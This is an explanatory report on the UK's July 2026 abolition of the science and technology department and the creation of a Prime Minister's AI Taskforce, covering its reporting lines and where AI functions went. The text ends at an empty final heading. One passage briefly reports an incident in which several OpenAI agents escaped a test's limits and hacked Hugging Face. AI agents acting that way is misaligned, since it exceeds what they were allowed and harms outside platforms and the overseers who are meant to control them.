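# The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce and the July 2026 reorganisation of UK government

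## What happened in July 2026?

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026, and by the end of that week he had reorganised the government's work on artificial intelligence. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for most of it, and shared out its functions. He moved AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector to the centre of government, close to the Prime Minister, along with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. A new unit at the centre, the AI Taskforce, directs and carries out the AI strategy and leads AI adoption across the public sector. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce, and Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it.

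### Departments, the Cabinet and the centre

Most of the British government's work happens in departments, each responsible for a field such as health or defence. A politician, usually titled Secretary of State, heads each department, and a civil servant called the permanent secretary manages it. Liz Kendall was DSIT's political head and Emran Mian its permanent secretary in the department's last weeks. Many departments also fund and oversee agencies and other public bodies that work with some independence from ministers.

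The Cabinet is the committee of senior ministers, chaired by the Prime Minister, that takes the government's main collective decisions. Every Secretary of State is a member, which is why White and Dunleavy (2010), in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, describe the pattern of departments as the framework for Cabinet membership. Abolishing a department usually removes a seat. A few other ministers "attend Cabinet", which means they can speak at its meetings but are not members. Most of them have no large department to run. The official list of Burnham's ministers, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), had five of them on 21 July, including Narayan. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, is right that he sits at Cabinet, but "cabinet-level" overstates his rank, which is Minister of State, one step below Secretary of State.

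The Cabinet Office is the department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, is the country's most senior civil servant and heads the civil service. "No.10" means the Prime Minister's office in Downing Street.

A Prime Minister can move responsibilities between departments, or open and close whole departments, without a prior vote in Parliament. Civil servants call this a machinery of government change. The Prime Minister normally announces it in a written statement, often with effect from the same day. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, counts it among the main levers of prime ministerial power. Changes of this kind created DSIT, expanded it several times and eventually closed it.

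### DSIT from 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative Prime Minister, created DSIT on 7 February 2023 from parts of two older departments. Science and innovation came from the former business department, and the digital side came from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which lost the word "Digital" from its name. *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), the paper that set out the change, gave as the reason the growing role of science and technology in the world economy and in daily life. Sunak's foreword promised "greater focus, dedicated leadership, and better-targeted resources".

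Only one of the new department's six priorities mentioned AI, and only briefly. It referred to a "pro-innovation approach" to regulating AI, after two bills on data and digital markets. Research funding was the first priority and online safety the last. The senior officials included Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who would chair the AI Taskforce three years later.

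The department's second phase began under Keir Starmer, who became Labour Prime Minister in July 2024. On 24 July, in a statement recorded in Hansard's *Machinery of Government* (2024), he moved three teams from the Cabinet Office to DSIT: the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds shared online services; the Central Digital and Data Office; and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a small team that builds AI tools for the public sector. DSIT was to become "the digital centre of government". Starmer argued that digital services and the levers for encouraging public and private innovation belonged in one department. Five months into the job, Secretary of State Peter Kyle defended the move to MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament. He said he had done it "not because I wanted to hoard power, influence and resource" but because the ability to deliver had to match the government's ambitions.

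Starmer also transferred responsibility for cyber security across government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025 (Starmer, *Machinery of Government*, 2025), and the department took in the UK Space Agency in April 2026. But in October 2025 he gave the Cabinet Office overall charge of a planned digital identity scheme and left DSIT to design and build it (UK Parliament, *Machinery of Government*, 2025). Nine months before Burnham's reorganisation, Starmer had therefore decided that one cross-government technology project needed to be led from the centre.

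By the summer of 2026 DSIT had a very wide remit, covering the AI Security Institute, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, GDS, online safety, telecoms and the sponsorship of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Kendall's evidence to MPs on 8 July, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), reflected that range. Asked for her main achievements, she began with a £500 million sovereign AI fund to back British AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, then cited a ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in technology and research.

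The hearing is also a fair example of how AI competed for attention inside a department built for technology. After that opening answer, the committee spent questions 3 to 29 on research funding, mostly on whether physics was facing cuts. Concerns that AI will now struggle for attention in a business department need to be weighed against the competition it already faced in the old one. Kendall offered to come back for further sessions, but she was out of government twelve days later.

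### The week of 20 July

Starmer had announced in June that he would resign. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester who had recently returned to the House of Commons, replaced him as Labour leader on 17 July. On 20 July the King asked Burnham to form a government. He became the seventh person to serve as prime minister since 2016 (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*).

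The first appointments came out that evening. The early version of the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) had only six names, including Louise Haigh, who became First Secretary of State and Minister for the Cabinet Office. By late evening the list was longer, and the job titles showed the reorganisation. Jonathan Reynolds was Secretary of State for Business, *Innovation, Science* and Trade, and Lisa Nandy, at culture, had "Digital" back in her title. Kendall had left and nobody had succeeded her. The last version of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) from 20 July listed Narayan's post as joint between the Cabinet Office and the culture department, but a day later it was joint between the Cabinet Office and the business department. The discrepancy may have been a clerical error, or ministers may still have been deciding which department should be responsible for AI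 when they announced the appointment.

On Tuesday 21 July Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, formally announced the changes on Burnham's behalf in a written statement (HLWS298). The fullest account of the statement is Markson (2026), *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. The statement confirmed the end of DSIT and created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), with Romeo in charge and Haigh expected to provide political leadership. The OPMC brings together No.10, a new Manchester office called No.10 North and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The AI Taskforce would sit inside the OPMC. An Institute for Government commission had recommended a body like the OPMC in 2024, before Burnham's leadership. Smith said the changes would take practical effect that day "where possible".

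The Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026) records an urgent question that Lord Clement-Jones asked about what abolition meant for the AI Security Institute (which he called by its former name, the AI Safety Institute), the Sovereign AI Fund, GDS and UKRI. That night, the updated list of ministers added Lord Vallance, until then science minister, to those who had left the government. Stanciuc reported that he had stepped down for personal reasons.

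The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet published on Wednesday 22 July, sets out the new structure function by function. In outline, science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), while digital government, telecoms and online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DDCMS). Much of this undoes the 2023 merger in which Sunak created DSIT, returning science to the business department and digital to the culture department. But responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which was not one of DSIT's parent departments.

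The government announced the Taskforce on Friday 24 July, in a press release headed *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Its chair was Vallance, who had left office three days earlier. The government described the Taskforce's basic purpose as directing and implementing the AI strategy, and gave it the lead on AI adoption across the public sector.

According to official pages, the Prime Minister changed on 20 July 2026 and DSIT was founded in February 2023, so the department had existed for almost three and a half years. Some press accounts give other dates. Stanciuc, for example, writes that Burnham took office on 21 July and that DSIT started less than two years earlier.

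### The government's reasons

The main reason ministers gave for closing DSIT was that technology does not need a department of its own, because every department depends on it. According to the fact sheet, "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of future industry, culture and public services. Baroness Anderson, the minister who answered Clement-Jones in the Lords, similarly argued that "we should not see science and technology as an isolated issue", according to City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'*.

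This argument took a different form for each receiving department. In DBIST, research would sit alongside the support firms need to start and grow, with closer links to the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund, two public sources of investment. In DDCMS, one Secretary of State would oversee broadcasting, social media and online safety, because the old boundaries between kinds of media have disappeared.

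Taken alone, this reasoning would also count against a separate unit for AI. If technology belongs inside every department, it is not obvious why one technology should get a taskforce, a minister at the Cabinet table and a Prime Ministerial adviser (also promised in the fact sheet). The government wanted AI to change public services quickly, and thought this called for "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister", modelled on the body that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The two arguments are consistent if all departments need AI but few will adopt it fast enough without being prompted. Neither the fact sheet nor the press release offers evidence that departments behave this way.

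City AM gave a less flattering account of the motive. It reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that the decision began inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then signed it off. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that officials at the centre had never liked losing their digital teams in 2024. The outcome only partly fits this account, because the Cabinet Office gained AI strategy and AISI, but GDS, the largest prize if the aim was to recover lost ground, went to the culture department.

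The fact sheet contains no cost estimate. The Institute for Government puts the direct cost of creating a department at £15 million or more, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity as staff adjust. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach*, published at the end of that first fortnight, applies the £15 million figure to mid-sized mergers as well. These sums are small compared with a research budget of around £10 billion, and the lost time matters more than the money because AI moves so fast.

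### AI and the devolution programme

In a speech in Manchester on 29 June, Burnham made "taking power out of the centre" his main proposal (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham promises biggest change of our lifetimes in leadership speech*). Outside Downing Street on 20 July, he traced the country's troubles to the 1980s, when, he said, "political power was centralised, economic power privatised" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer). The first large sign of how he meant to change this was No.10 North, which he opened on 24 July, the day of the Taskforce announcement. He told staff there that it would be "the situation room for growth", where mayors and departments could settle their differences (Markson, 2026, *'This is where Whitehall meets the rest of the country'*).

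A week later the Cabinet agreed that central government must become "smaller and more strategic". Under its new rule of "devolving by default", a Secretary of State who wants to keep a policy or service at national level must justify doing so. In a briefing, the House of Lords Library lists the abolition of DSIT as part of this programme of "rewiring the state".

The centre was supposed to do less, and in July the Cabinet Office handed over its work on equality, public-sector fraud, investment security and digital identity policy (Burnham had cancelled the identity scheme itself). But the centre also took on two large subjects: regional growth and devolution, which went to No.10 North, and AI. Ministers evidently thought AI was one of the few subjects a smaller centre should handle itself. Burnham linked it to the rest of his programme with a favourite phrase, saying he wanted AI to power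 "a new industrial revolution that drives good growth in every postcode".

The Taskforce does not fit perfectly with the Cabinet's decision, at the same meeting, to give local areas more democratic control over health, policing and education. These are among the services where AI might save the most work. If both plans go ahead, the Taskforce will be urging AI on organisations that ministers have chosen to control less.

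Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the new Prime Minister had scattered technology policy across government and that experts were divided over the change. Dom Hallas, who runs the lobby group Startup Coalition, told City AM that AI policy was moving nearer the centre, while responsibility for technology as a whole was now split between three departments. Until July, one full member of the Cabinet had technology as her entire job. AI now has a minister who attends Cabinet without being a full member, and a unit next to No.10 in the OPMC. Two full members are responsible for the rest of technology policy alongside trade, steel, broadcasting and sport. It is not yet clear whether moving AI to the centre will give it more influence or leave responsibility for it more dispersed.

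## What is the AI Taskforce, and who answers to whom?

The AI Taskforce is a team of civil servants at the centre of government, not a department or regulator. Burnham created it by announcement, without an Act of Parliament, so it has no legal powers of its own and can act only through the ministers and officials above it. Its reporting lines therefore matter more than an ordinary department's, and they are more complicated.

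### The remit

The government wants the Taskforce to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity across the country", according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Taskforce directs the AI strategy and leads AI adoption in the public sector.

The scope of the adoption work is unclear. The press release refers to the whole public sector. In its fact sheet two days earlier, the Cabinet Office claimed the lead on adoption "across the Civil Service" and, in the next sentence, responsibility for "public sector AI adoption". Besides the civil service, which staffs central departments and their agencies, the public sector includes hospitals, state schools, police forces and councils. These employ far more people, and the Cabinet Office does not manage them.

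The Taskforce can write a strategy for the growth part of its aim, but it needs the business department (DBIST) to carry out much of it. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) summarises a September letter from the government to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to the letter, the Cabinet Office is responsible for overall AI strategy, but DBIST keeps some AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure. The main link between the Taskforce and DBIST is Narayan, who is a minister in both.

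### The OPMC and the Cabinet Office

Official documents differ on where this work belongs. According to the fact sheet, the Taskforce is in the OPMC, but AI strategy, public-sector adoption and AISI "move to the Cabinet Office". According to the press release, responsibility for AISI moves to the OPMC. Baroness Anderson told the Lords the same, Computer Weekly reported. Narayan's official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists the Taskforce, the strategy, AISI and public-sector adoption under the Cabinet Office.

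All of these can be true if the OPMC is part of the Cabinet Office, since a team in the OPMC would then also be in the Cabinet Office. This is the most natural reading. The Cabinet Office is the department, and the OPMC is a grouping at its core that includes No.10, which has long counted as part of the Cabinet Office for administrative purposes. Haigh and Narayan both hold Cabinet Office titles, and the Cabinet Office issues the announcements about the Taskforce.

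The reverse is not always true, because the Cabinet Office has other parts, including the new OneGov Delivery Agency. The agency will manage services such as civil service recruitment, pensions and security vetting at arm's length. The fact sheet puts it in the "Cabinet Office Family", but according to Markson's account of the Lords statement, the OPMC oversees it.

The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it could matter for who accounts for spending. Every department has an accounting officer, normally its permanent secretary, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public funds. Romeo heads the OPMC, but neither the fact sheet nor the press release names the official who will account for the Taskforce's spending.

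### The reporting lines

| Who | Part in the Taskforce | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Kanishka Narayan | Leads it as AI minister | Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office, Jonathan Reynolds at DBIST |
| Ollie Ilott | Runs it as director general | Antonia Romeo and Narayan |
| Antonia Romeo | Heads the OPMC as Cabinet Secretary | The Prime Minister |
| Lord Vallance | Chairs it | The Prime Minister |
| Louise Haigh | Hosts it as First Secretary of State | The Prime Minister |
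| Adviser on AI (vacant) | Supports it | The Prime Minister |

The government has not specified whom Narayan reports to. The table entry follows the usual convention that a minister of state works for the senior minister in the department. Under that convention, he reports to two senior ministers because his post is joint.

**Narayan** entered Parliament in July 2024 and held the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks, Parliamentary Under-Secretary, at DSIT until Burnham promoted him. His Cabinet Office portfolio covers the Taskforce's work and an AI Economics Institute shared with the Treasury. In DBIST (which the government has abbreviated to "BIST" since 27 July), he is responsible for AI policy, AI adoption in the wider economy, semiconductors, robotics and several investment programmes. *Oli Tao*, a profile from CSaP, a policy centre at Cambridge, describes a senior private secretary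 who covers AI for both Reynolds and Narayan and works across the two departments.

As the minister in charge, Narayan can set the Taskforce's priorities, approve its proposals and argue for them at Cabinet. He also answers to Parliament for AI. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to him about a July incident in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She also asked about the governance of ARIA, a public research funder that appears in neither of his portfolios. Three days later Narayan gave the Commons a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), on that summer's incidents and the government's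 response.

Narayan cannot give orders to another minister's department. Acts of Parliament usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", and a minister of state uses them on behalf of the Secretary of State he works for. Narayan was right to say in July that AI was "now at the UK Cabinet's table", but most of the people at that table outrank him.

**Ilott** is the senior official, a director general, which is one grade below a permanent secretary. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his appointment on 10 August, two and a half weeks after the launch. The government had already said that Narayan would "lead" the Taskforce. As in most government teams, Narayan, the minister, decides what the Taskforce should do, and Ilott manages the people who do it.

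Ilott knows the centre of government well. According to his earlier government profile, *Ollie Ilott*, he was a founding director of AISI, ran the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office and led the strategy team in the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce. He had been DSIT's interim director general for AI since August 2025, and by June 2026 his brief there also covered online harms, quantum technology and engineering biology, according to London Tech Week's speaker profile. His Taskforce job is narrower and closer to the Prime Minister. Burnham changed the Taskforce's place in government much more than the people running AI policy, since Ilott, Narayan and Vallance were all at DSIT until July.

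A director general can move staff around, advise ministers and negotiate with officials in other departments. Those officials do not work for him, and he cannot commit a minister to anything.

**Romeo** has more reach. In an ordinary department Ilott would report to a permanent secretary, but Romeo, his manager here, heads the whole civil service and can take up a problem with any permanent secretary in Whitehall. Burnham used this route in November after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, when he asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Romeo can press a permanent secretary to act, but she cannot overrule the Secretary of State whom that permanent secretary serves.

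**Vallance** has the most direct access to the Prime Minister but the least formal authority. He was a minister for two years from 5 July 2024, according to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*, and became chair after leaving the government. He can no longer take decisions for a department or speak for ministers in the House of Lords, although as a peer he can still speak there for himself. He can tell Burnham directly if a department is stalling. He also has contacts in science and industry that few officials could match, and the government expects him to use them. A chair usually runs a board's meetings, but the government has not said whether the Taskforce has a board.

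**Haigh**'s role is the least clear. The press release describes the Taskforce as "based with" her, which is not the same as reporting to her. *Ministerial Appointments* lists three titles for her. First Secretary of State signals seniority but brings no department or powers. Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster is an old office with few duties, which Prime Ministers often give to a minister whose real work is elsewhere. Her main job is Minister for the Cabinet Office. Unlike Narayan, she is a full member of the Cabinet, and her work already extends across departments. In September, she wrote to every minister jointly with the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Attorney General, in a letter published as *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026). She can broker an agreement between two departments and take to Cabinet an argument that Narayan might lose alone, but she cannot direct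 another Secretary of State either.

The government had promised clear accountability to the Prime Minister. Under the structure it announced, the Taskforce has plenty of access to Burnham, through Romeo, Vallance and two ministers, but its accountability to him is less clear. It reports to Romeo and Narayan, and the only person in the announcement who reports directly to the Prime Minister is a chair with no executive power. If public-sector adoption stalls, Burnham could reasonably ask any of four people why, and each could reasonably say that another was responsible.

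### The Prime Minister's Adviser on AI

According to the July fact sheet, a Prime Ministerial adviser on AI would support the Taskforce. Jade Leung already held that post. Starmer had appointed her in 2025, when she was chief technology officer of AISI, and she reported to both him and the Technology Secretary (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*). Abolishing DSIT ended her reporting line to the Technology Secretary. Such an adviser has influence only while the Prime Minister listens, and has no authority over staff in the Taskforce or elsewhere.

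On 23 September the government announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In the announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new Adviser "in due course".

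In October Burnham was looking for an AI adviser for the Downing Street policy unit, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. The government had not named one by early December. The role would involve advising him on frontier AI and on AI in public services, and preparing for AI's effect on jobs, particularly the junior professional jobs that new graduates take. It may be Leung's old post with a broader brief or a separate one.

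The vacancy came at a bad time, as Burnham spent late November dealing with the possibility that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human involvement. He drew on conversations with AISI and spoke directly to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Vallance and Leung could still advise him, but he had no full-time adviser whose only job was to help him weigh what the companies and his own officials were telling him.

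### Budget, staff and terms

By early December the government had published no budget, staff numbers or list of members for the Taskforce. It had also not published terms of reference, which would normally set out a unit's powers, duties and lifespan. The only people it had publicly attached to the Taskforce were Leung and those in the table.

Sunak's government gave more detail in 2023, when it set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the announcement of its chair, included an initial £100 million and a promise of "delegated authority", meaning freedom to take some decisions without seeking higher approval. Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Burnham's Taskforce has a much wider remit, but the government announced neither funding nor delegated authority when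 it launched.

According to the Prime Minister's Office, the autumn Budget added £500 million to test frontier AI, fund cyber defences that use AI and protect local services such as schools and hospitals. The last Spending Review had already provided £200 million. This money is mostly for security, and the government has not described any of it as the Taskforce's budget.

The government has also not said how long Vallance's appointment lasts, how many days a week it takes or whether he receives a salary. The time commitment matters because on the same day he became chair of the Oxford to Cambridge Growth Corridor, a large regional development project.

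Published terms would also show how the government handles any outside interests, an issue MPs had already raised about a different appointment. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, intended to remain chair of ARIA while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made beforehand. Her letter does not criticise Vallance, but it shows that the committee expects to see such arrangements in writing.

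### The AI Cabinet Committee

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that he was setting up a Cabinet committee on AI and would chair it. A Cabinet committee is a smaller group of ministers whose decisions carry the same authority as those of the full Cabinet. Every minister, including those who argued against a decision, must support it in public or resign.

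The Taskforce had lacked a committee that could hear both sides of a disagreement between departments and make a decision that binds them. Narayan could raise AI at Cabinet, but full Cabinet has a crowded agenda and rarely works through the details of such disagreements. Vallance could speak to the Prime Minister privately, but those conversations didn't bind anyone. Because Burnham chairs the committee, departments can't appeal its decisions to anyone more senior.

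The committee may not spend much time on the Taskforce's business. The Prime Minister's Office described the committee's purpose as unlocking AI's opportunities "while managing it safely", which covers adoption as well as risk. But Burnham announced it while warning about losing control of AI, alongside plans for an international agreement on safety, and the announcement does not mention the Taskforce. By early December, the government had not said which ministers would sit on the committee, how often it would meet, or whether Narayan would be a member. It had also not said whether the Taskforce would prepare the committee's papers, which would give the Taskforce a good deal of influence over what the committee discusses.

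### An illustrative dispute

In a hypothetical case, the Taskforce wants a department to give its caseworkers an AI tool that summarises files. The tool has worked well elsewhere, but the department refuses. The department would have to pay for the licences from its own budget, and its Secretary of State worries that a bad summary could lead to a wrong decision on a claim.

Ilott would probably start with the department's officials. He could show them results from other departments and offer help with the introduction, but he could not insist. The centre of government has usually had to work this way. In early July, before Burnham took office, the Cabinet Office advertised for an AI innovation director on up to £163,000 a year. The director would be responsible for "championing, coordinating and tracking" adoption across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers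 up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026), but those tasks do not involve telling departments what to do.

If that failed, Romeo could speak to the permanent secretary. This might be enough if the objection were technical or the department were slow. But the permanent secretary is also the accounting officer and has to be satisfied that the licences are worth the money. An accounting officer who is not satisfied can ask for a written direction to go ahead, but it has to come from the department's own minister, who in this case objects to the tool.

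The argument would then move to the politicians. Narayan could make his case to the Secretary of State, who outranks him and could refuse. Haigh would have a better chance, especially with help from John Healey, the Chancellor. The Treasury controls departmental budgets, so Healey could offer to pay for the licences or make their use a condition of other funding. Many Whitehall disputes end with this sort of bargain, but the Taskforce has no published budget of its own to bargain with.

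As chair, Vallance could skip all of these stages and go straight to Burnham, the Prime Minister. He would have to choose his cases, because if he complained about every reluctant department, Burnham would soon be less willing to listen.

If nobody gave way, the Prime Minister could settle the matter, either in a private meeting or through the new committee. The Secretary of State would then have to accept the decision or resign. The department's minister and officials would still be the ones buying the software, and they could do it slowly. If they delayed too long, Burnham could replace the minister or move the responsibility elsewhere, as Starmer did in October 2025 when he put the Cabinet Office in overall charge of digital identity.

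A Prime Minister has time for only a few such disputes, so the Taskforce's everyday influence will depend on whether departments believe Burnham would back it if they refused. He has not yet had to show in public that he would.

His authority would also be much weaker if the reluctant body were a council or a police force. Neither he nor the committee could tell a council to use the tool, so they would need legislation, conditions attached to a grant or the council's agreement.

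## Where did the science and technology department's AI work go?

Burnham split DSIT's AI work between the Cabinet Office, the business department (DBIST) and the culture department (DDCMS). The government took weeks to say who was in charge of some subjects, and MPs were still asking about copyright in mid-October.

### The new map

The Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July was the first official account of the split. It made clear where AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and online safety went, but did not mention AI regulation or copyright. It also left out compute (computing power for AI developers), the AI Growth Zones, where the government tries to speed up data centre construction, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Kendall had put sovereign AI first among her achievements only two weeks earlier.

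On 8 September, Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy, the senior ministers of the three departments, wrote jointly to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which published the letter the next day. According to MLex, the ministers said that DBIST was responsible for AI growth, innovation and infrastructure, and that some transfers were unfinished.

The table below combines the fact sheet, the joint letter, Narayan's published portfolio and ministers' later correspondence. "Probably" marks an inference from a department's wider brief.

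| DSIT function | New home | When it became clear |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Cabinet Office (AI Taskforce) | July |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office, but GDS and i.AI are in DDCMS | July |
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | July |
| AI regulation | Cabinet Office in practice | September, when Narayan answered for it |
| AI and copyright | No confirmed lead department | Still unclear to MPs on 13 October |
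| Sovereign AI Unit | Probably DBIST, under growth and innovation | September at the earliest |
| Compute and AI Growth Zones | Probably DBIST, under infrastructure | September at the earliest |
| AI adoption in the wider economy | DBIST | After July, in Narayan's portfolio |
| Emerging technologies | DBIST | July in outline |
| Research funding | DBIST | July in outline |
| Online safety and disinformation | DDCMS | July |

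If the inferences are right, the Cabinet Office writes the AI strategy while DBIST holds most of the money for AI growth, including research grants, computing power and investment in companies. Those budgets belong to Reynolds as Secretary of State, not to Narayan.

The replies to Onwurah's letter of 4 September show how the work is now divided. She sent all her questions to Narayan, about the Hugging Face incident and about Matt Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister at DBIST, replied to the ARIA questions on 18 September because his department sponsors ARIA, and left the AI safety questions for Narayan to answer. Under DSIT, one Secretary of State would have been responsible for both sets of questions.

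McDonald's reply also contains some evidence that the work carried on during the reorganisation. Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, ten days after the government announced the break-up. In August they assessed the conflict of interest and agreed safeguards, including a rule that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. He resigned as chair anyway on 6 September, four days after his new job became public, and agreed to stay until 6 November while DBIST looked for a successor. The reorganisation did not stop officials from dealing with the case, and McDonald met Onwurah's deadline, though MPs may think the safeguards were too weak.

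### Regulation and copyright

Regulation was the easier of the two subjects to trace. On 16 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that covers DBIST, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied a week later from the Cabinet Office. He denied having sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*, which he said set out the government's approach. He wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit them to a new law.

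Narayan holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and DBIST and answers for AI regulation in both, so it matters little to an MP or a company which department is formally responsible for it.

Copyright is harder because the departments' natural allies disagree about it. AI companies want to train their models on books, music and pictures, and many owners of those works want payment or a veto. DDCMS speaks for the creative industries, DBIST for business growth, and the Cabinet Office for the AI strategy. In March the government stopped favouring an opt-out regime, which would have let developers train on copyright works unless the owners objected, but it had not decided what to do instead.

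On 13 October, twelve weeks after the reorganisation, the Commons culture committee's chair Dame Caroline Dinenage asked the creative industries minister Ian Murray who was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she noted that DDCMS had promised to work with other departments but that it "remains unclear which minister and department have lead responsibility".

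Dinenage also asked about a consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's face or voice. The government had scheduled it for the summer of 2026, but it had still not begun. She wanted to know whether a planned taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would still produce an interim report in the autumn. The missed consultation is the clearest case of AI policy being delayed after July. The lack of a confirmed lead minister made it easy to postpone, but the reorganisation may not have caused the delay, since a new Prime Minister often reviews the last one's plans.

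Copyright would have been awkward under the old structure too, because DSIT and the culture department were separate before July and had to reconcile the interests of AI companies and artists. Burnham could have used the reorganisation to put one minister in charge of copyright, but he added a third department to the negotiation instead.

### The argument over abolition

Onwurah's committee held a hearing on the abolition on 15 September. The committee invited three pairs of witnesses:

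- Simon Kaye of the think tank Re:State and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, on how government works
- Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) and Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, on science
- Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute, a former director of i.AI, and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, on technology

The committee published the transcripts on 24 September without a report. It had set up the hearing as a single session outside any inquiry, and such sessions do not usually lead to a report. Several of the witnesses or their organisations had already commented publicly over the summer, and most of them were worried.

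The government argued that technology belongs inside every department. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham's First Cabinet* reported some support from Greg Clark, a Conservative former business secretary, who thought the change could break down silos and make the department more joined-up. Clark had run a similar arrangement, a business department that included science, and later chaired the Commons science committee.

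BCS, the professional body for IT, also saw possible gains. Its *all change in government departments for the tech sector* lists closer work between UKRI, industry and investors, and more help for turning research into products outside the "Golden Triangle" of London, Oxford and Cambridge. BCS also hoped that basic research would fit better with industrial strategy. Putting science and business under one Secretary of State could plausibly bring all three. But these are mostly benefits for science, and BCS named disruption to AI governance as one of two risks to avoid.

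For AI, the reorganisation only partly applied the principle of putting technology inside every department. The fact sheet divided DSIT's functions among three departments but gave none to health, education or justice, where AI could change the most public services. Those departments have the same technology teams as before, and the Taskforce is responsible for persuading them to use more AI. Onwurah wrote in August that the idea of embedding technology more widely "has merit", according to *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026).

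The Institute for Government made the fullest argument against abolition. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop calls the department's creation a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation. It brought related subjects together, and business and scientists welcomed it. A dedicated department also signalled to other countries that Britain took technology seriously. In Dunlop's view, Burnham broke up DSIT just after it had done the hard work of establishing itself.

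Dunlop concedes that DSIT had a poor start. It struggled to influence other departments, and taking on digital government in 2024 brought more internal reorganisation and trouble filling senior posts. A defender of abolition could argue that a department with little influence was the wrong place to lead work on a technology that every other department needs. Dunlop argues that Burnham should have given DSIT stronger backing instead of closing it.

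Much depends on whether DSIT was weak because it was new or because no department of its kind could have had much influence. Its record cannot show which, because it spent its last two years absorbing the teams Starmer had given it and never worked as a settled "digital centre of government". Critics can fairly point to slow progress, but it is odd to respond with another reorganisation when the previous one caused some of the delay.

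Scientists worried instead about the place of science in DBIST. Nurse said on 21 July that it was essential that science was "in no way a junior partner" in the department (Royal Society, *Changes to government science department*). In a later letter to McDonald, CaSE asked who was responsible for UKRI, research funding and long-term research strategy, and warned of uncertainty for universities and businesses. A former ministerial adviser was more hopeful, telling Times Higher Education that the closure signalled a wish for a "fresh start" on science funding (*Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*, 2026). A fresh start might improve the system, but it would also prolong the uncertainty that CaSE wanted to end.

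### What the move costs

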